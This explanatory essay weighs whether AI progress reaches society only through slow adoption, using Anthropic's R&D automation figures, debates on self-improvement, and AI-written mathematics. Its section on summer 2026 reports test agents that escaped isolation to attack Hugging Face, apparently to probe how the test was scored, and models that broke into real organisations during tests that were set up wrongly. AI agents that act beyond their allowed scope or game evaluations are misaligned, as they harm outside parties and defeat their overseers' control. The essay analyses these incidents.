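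Alexander admits that industry will have more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories, but he thinks AI can help overcome them by assisting with intellectual and bureaucratic work. His claim about a few important adopters therefore depends on AI being able to integrate itself. If it can't, a superintelligence in a laboratory would still have to go through the same partners' meetings and planning offices as any other technology to reach the economy.

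Sarma and colleagues consider fast progress inside laboratories combined with slow change outside. They report that some people find this especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what was happening.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in building AI. They range from enormous to modest, depending on what they measure.

| Figure | What it measures |
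|---|---|
| Over 80% of code, May 2026 | Share of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code that it can trace to Claude |
| 8 times the code, second quarter of 2026 | Lines the typical engineer merged per day, compared with 2024 |
| 4 times the output, March 2026 | Median guess of 130 research staff about their own output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI |
| 26% of the work, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under a person's supervision |
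| Less than twice as fast, August 2026 | Anthropic's judgement of how much AI speeds up its research as a whole |

The 80% figure is fairly strict. It covers only production code, Anthropic's tracing misses some of Claude's work, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experiments. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, while Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, put his own at 100%. The January and May figures are not comparable enough to show a trend.

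Anthropic considers the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it ignores quality. It also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold gain its staff reported. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, puts the gain at about 1.55. This means roughly that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast. For research engineering alone, the estimate is 1.75. The author has low confidence in the overall estimate, but thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4.

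The 26% comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic sorted its work using internal records such as Slack messages. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two thirds must have been at AL3. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

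Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% six months later, but part of that jump may come from the scale. If models improve smoothly and a lot of work is just below the threshold between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement can move much of it to AL4 in a few months. People's contribution would then have changed more gradually than the index did.

The last row of the table matters most for Alexander's argument. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report describes its research as significantly faster because of AI, but the company doesn't yet believe it is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is consistent with the 80%. By the bottleneck formula, if writing code took a quarter of a researcher's time, writing it instantly would speed up the researcher by only a third. Code review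 is already the next bottleneck at Anthropic, because staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. They also have far more ideas and half-finished tools than they can pursue.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of agents either. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. By August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, so by headcount the prediction was already coming true. If each agent did even a tenth of a researcher's work, they would amount to 3,000 extra staff, and one would expect research to be noticeably faster. Many of them were probably doing small tasks for the same people or waiting for the same scarce computing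 power.

All the figures in the table come from the company that sells the product, though it has published numbers that weaken the dramatic interpretation as well as numbers that support it. Outside checks are beginning. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its employees'. METR's October assessment isn't enough to determine how much of the faster growth in model scores came from AI's help, since computing power and staff may have grown too.

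Even so, Anthropic's experience is useful as a best case for adoption. Its staff are experts, no law prevents them from using the tool, and the people who make it work at the same company. Claude's share of the merged code rose from the low single digits, in percentage terms, before Claude Code's launch in February 2025 to above 80% fifteen months later. That is extremely fast for an entire organisation to change how it does its main job. A hospital or a bank will presumably take longer, and people disagree about whether it will take three years or thirty.

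### Would self-improvement change the argument?

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and the successor does the same. Specialists' opinions on it vary widely. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes disagreement about how likely rapid automation of AI research is. Some people see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report still treats rapid automation as a potential source of major strategic surprise and recommends preparing for it.

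The idea is appealing because speedups compound. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation makes work on the next 1.5 times as fast. The second takes eight months, the third a little over five, and so on. If this continued forever, an endless series of generations would fit into three years. That can't happen, because some steps can't be shortened. If every generation needs two months of training and testing that AI can't speed up, progress settles at just under six generations a year, which would still be very fast.

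This arithmetic also requires the speed-up to stay at 1.5 each time. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff, the sudden leap in capability that the arithmetic suggests. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that, as problems get harder, research may need more automation just to keep its present pace. On that view, the 26% could rise to 60% with little change in the pace of progress.

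A lot depends on whether AI can choose good research questions as well as answer them. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude seems to be good at avoiding researchers' mistakes but still well behind their best decisions. Because the judge was also Claude, the percentages may favour Claude's suggestions.

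Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss the subject, because they think the limits outside an AI system would remain however well it redesigned itself. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that self-improvement wouldn't be an exception to the usual patterns of diffusion. Six new generations of models a year wouldn't help the law firm much if its partners discuss fees only once a year.

Anthropic, which expects far more from self-improvement, agrees with part of this. It writes that greater intelligence doesn't let anyone find out early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows. It thinks such bottlenecks would set the pace of change for most people, even if the laboratories ran as fast as their computers.

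Some limits on adoption are set by time, most clearly elections and decades of drug use. Others are set by permission, such as a licence to practise law, or by labour shortages, such as too few engineers to write connectors. All three are external to the AI system, but a capable system could remove much of the labour shortage. It might also make permission easier to get. Alexander's suggestion that AI could cut red tape has some basis, since an agent could draft the application, find the relevant precedents and write to every legislator.

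But opponents can use AI too. In the fight over Utah's legal experiment, AI would have let both sides produce more briefs, and the reformers might not have won. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar arms race in scientific research. Alexander's argument works only if the AI is much better at persuasion than whatever its opponents use, or if officials want to be persuaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external to AI systems, and they describe their view as partly a prescription. This makes their forecast less secure than it appears. A rule that requires a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis slows adoption only as long as legislators keep it. A government that feared falling behind a rival could abolish the rule in a month, even without superintelligence.

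Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. This is hard to square with their claim about external limits, because self-improvement would not threaten the thesis if the limits were strictly external. The footnote is better read as an admission that some of the limits may depend on capability, and that nobody will know which ones until a much more capable system meets them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that, if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong.

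In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about social effects mostly went in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a conversation with one of them. One forecast proves little, but it fits their view that knowing how fast methods improve isn't enough to predict what society will do with them.

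### What to watch for

Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the question gradually, since people who expect rapid diffusion can always say that today's systems are too weak to be a fair test. That is true of claims about superintelligence, but AI can do its own integration to varying degrees. If this does speed up adoption, weaker versions of the effect should appear as models improve.

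| What to measure | Evidence that AI speeds up its own adoption | Evidence that people still set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Integration for each new customer | Suppliers need fewer engineers, and customers go from contract to daily use sooner | Suppliers need fewer engineers, but customers take as long as before |
| Firms built around AI | They take a growing share of sales in fields such as law and insurance | They stay small or sell mainly to technology companies |
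| Research inside laboratories | The overall speed-up passes two and rises with each generation | Claude's share of the code nears 100% while the speed-up levels off |
| Courts and regulators | They use AI and decide cases sooner | They use AI, but new filings keep the queues as long |

Company figures on code will be of limited help with the third row. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a wider set of measures, including the capital share of spending on AI research, which is the part spent on things like computers rather than people. That share should rise if AI were replacing researchers, but it would also rise if companies simply trained larger models, so it should be read alongside a measure of results. At the daily rate OpenAI reported for October 2026, its median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of AI in a working year, which suggests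 that the company's research spending may already be shifting from people to computing.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should revise their slower timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has passed that threshold depends on what "substantially" means. In August, the company was about halfway there if only work that Claude leads counts, but had already passed it if work that Claude shares with people under close direction counts as well.

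Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their agent leaderboard, HAL, into an early warning system that shows when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields. They regard crossing these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for such effects, and expect it to test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. A field where nothing had changed two years after agents crossed the threshold would be strong evidence for their view.

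The first row of the table may be the easiest to fill in, because suppliers know when each customer signed and how many of its staff use the product each day. If OpenAI and Anthropic published the median time from contract to regular use, separately for banks, hospitals and software firms, anybody could see whether each new model was shortening that time.

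## Can a model affect the world before anyone adopts it?

The time from contract to regular use matters only for effects that reach the world through a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader claim that benefits and risks arise at deployment, and their guide in AI as Normal Technology concludes from this that people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development". Criminal use, accidents during testing and discoveries by unreleased models are possible counterexamples to the claim about deployment.

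### Misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some harms can occur before diffusion. In an essay of 21 May 2026, which the Knight First Amendment Institute also published, they base their jobs forecast on slow diffusion, but they base their case on misuse on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They treat misuse differently because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology.

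A fraudster needs no training budget, new billing system or approval from a regulator, so a model can cause harm quickly even when it diffuses slowly. Because he does need access to the model, his crime still comes after deployment, which is consistent with the claim that risks arise at that stage.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders can keep up, and their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for a brief period in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

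They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than rely on keeping dangerous models out of circulation. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Resilience also depends on diffusion, because defenders have to adopt new protections. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which tend to change slowly. Suppose restrictions keep a capability from the public for four months, and a hospital takes twelve months to buy and install the matching defences. The hospital is then exposed to attackers for eight months. Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs, but here it leaves organisations vulnerable for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan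 don't draw this connection, but they admit that the United States government has been poor at the funding and coordination that resilience requires.

### Thompson's split verdict

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that the scheme applies to the economy. He considers it normal for a new technology to create bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs and create others, and go through a chaotic period before safety rules catch up. He finds that some seemingly vulnerable jobs, such as radiology, are still growing.

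He is much less comfortable using the scheme to judge danger. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he fears attacks on computer systems and biological attacks, and thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it acquires abilities even its developers didn't foresee. He concludes that governments may have to take extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

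Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson is vague about what those measures would be. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear that a government trying to keep powerful models out of circulation would end up licensing each release and restricting open-weight models.

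Thompson's position is consistent because the two halves of Kapoor and Narayanan's case rest on different premises. Someone can agree that law firms will take decades to reorganise and still expect attackers to gain an advantage over defenders next year. Census figures on how many firms use AI can't settle the disagreement, because they don't measure how attackers and defenders compare.

### The tests of summer 2026

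From 11 to 13 July 2026, an attack hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their cyber abilities.

METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August, the same day as reports from OpenAI and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

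At the end of July Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. According to Anadolu Agency, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests that dated back to April, and harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Most of the public information about these cases comes from Anthropic.

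No customer had asked for any of this, so on one reading, development itself had effects on the world. OpenAI's safety policy also suggests that risk can begin before release. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until the company has specified suitable safeguards. If risk began only at release, halting the release would be enough. Platformer asked whether the model in the July test had reached that level, and OpenAI didn't answer that day. Platformer also credits the incident with producing an industry security alliance that Nvidia launched that month.

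On the other reading, a test that can reach the internet is already a deployment. The same agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a machine with no route to the internet. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, comes close to this view in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He says OpenAI relied on a single initial assessment of the model's intent, although a long-running task can create new risks and gain new capabilities. He would reassess what the model can do and whether the task should continue at each change. A company would supervise a system in service the same way. Alabi was speaking less than two weeks after the attack, before the detailed reports came out.

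Narayanan and Kapoor would probably prefer the second reading, which counts any contact between a model and the outside world as deployment, not only its release to users. But that reading makes the claim that risks arise at deployment almost impossible to refute, and also less comforting. They argue in their guide that the long chain from capability to impact gives individuals, institutions and lawmakers many chances to intervene. In July, almost all of those chances were inside OpenAI, which hadn't meant its agents to get out and didn't trace the attack to them until a week after it ended.

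The speed of development also starts to matter. If each long test has a probability *q* of reaching an outside system, the chance of at least one incident in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance (*q*) of causing an incident, a company that runs 100 tests has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a company that runs 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Better safeguards would lower *q*, and more capable models might raise it. A laboratory that develops models faster probably runs more tests, so the guide's advice not to worry about speed doesn't apply to this risk.

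The remedies in the May essays would have done little to prevent these incidents. Thompson's limits on what companies may sell don't apply to a test, and holding back a release, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6.1 Astra, comes too late. Medicine is a better precedent, since regulators review a human trial before it begins, long before the drug can be sold. A similar rule for AI tests would not be especially extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, because the harm has already happened, the rule would fall on the company responsible, and a legislature could pass it in the ordinary way.

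The July attack also gives their view some support. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it, so defences outside the laboratory were working.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Unreleased models can also produce useful work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the manuscripts came from an internal model, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The mathematicians on the independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

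Computers have done much of the checking so far. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent groups in October and listed 19 whose headline result carried a Lean label, but did not run the code. Nobody had peer-reviewed any of the manuscripts at that point.

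Human checking is slower and has found many mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers needed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen within days. Liu's group also ran its own error-finding agent on eleven of the preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

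That is fairly encouraging, although eleven papers on central problems may not be typical of the rest. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

A proof that passes in Lean can still leave questions for people to answer. In September, OpenAI released a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs.

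People also have to agree that the theorem answers the original question. In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but that they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the official statement of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof. Running the code again wouldn't answer his objection, because it is about what the theorem means.

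### Does an unchecked proof have an impact?

A model can change what people do before anyone adopts it. One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximate answers are out of practical reach. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own before OpenAI published anything, because of rumours that an AI proof was coming.

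Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the manuscript has a Lean certificate, but that a day after the proofs were released, apparently almost no human had understood any of them. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without AI help. Experts in other fields had the same trouble. Melissa Lee of Monash University recalls in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague would have binned one of the papers if he had received it as a journal editor.

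These early effects depend on what people believe, whether or not the mathematics is right. A researcher might have dropped a problem because of one of the three withdrawn manuscripts and lost weeks of work before the withdrawal. An unchecked result can therefore have an impact, but it is hard to call that impact a benefit until somebody knows the result is true.

Use comes later still, and there is little so far. Xie reports using a lemma from one manuscript, about the limits of simple logic circuits, to extend the original theorem from circuits of depth three to circuits of every fixed depth. The proof is to appear in a separate paper, so this example needs checking too.

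Another manuscript claims that computers can multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with a previous best of about *n*^2.37. Scientific computing depends heavily on this operation, but Xie notes that the proof doesn't supply a method, so engineers can't use it directly. In Mint, Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, calls the Yang–Mills result an important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, because they already had good reason to trust the theory.

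A new proof is better seen as an invention that still has to diffuse. Specialists have to check it, understand it and find a use for it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's long causal chain. But nobody outside OpenAI had to adopt the model for this to begin, because the model stayed in the laboratory and only its output reached mathematicians. The same would be true of a drug that an unreleased model designed.

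### How many people have to act

Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme fits effects that need many users and changed institutions much better than effects that need only one actor.

| Effect | Who has to act | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper legal services | Law firms, clients, courts and regulators | Changes in habits, prices and rules |
| An attack using a released model | One attacker | Access to the model and the state of the target's defences |
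| A break-in during a test | Nobody outside the laboratory | How the company runs its tests |
| A useful theorem | The laboratory, then specialists | How quickly specialists can check and apply it |

Single actors can be slow as well. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack would still have to obtain materials, access specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can make those steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This delay comes from physical work and controls on it, so surveys of how many firms use AI would not show how long it will last.
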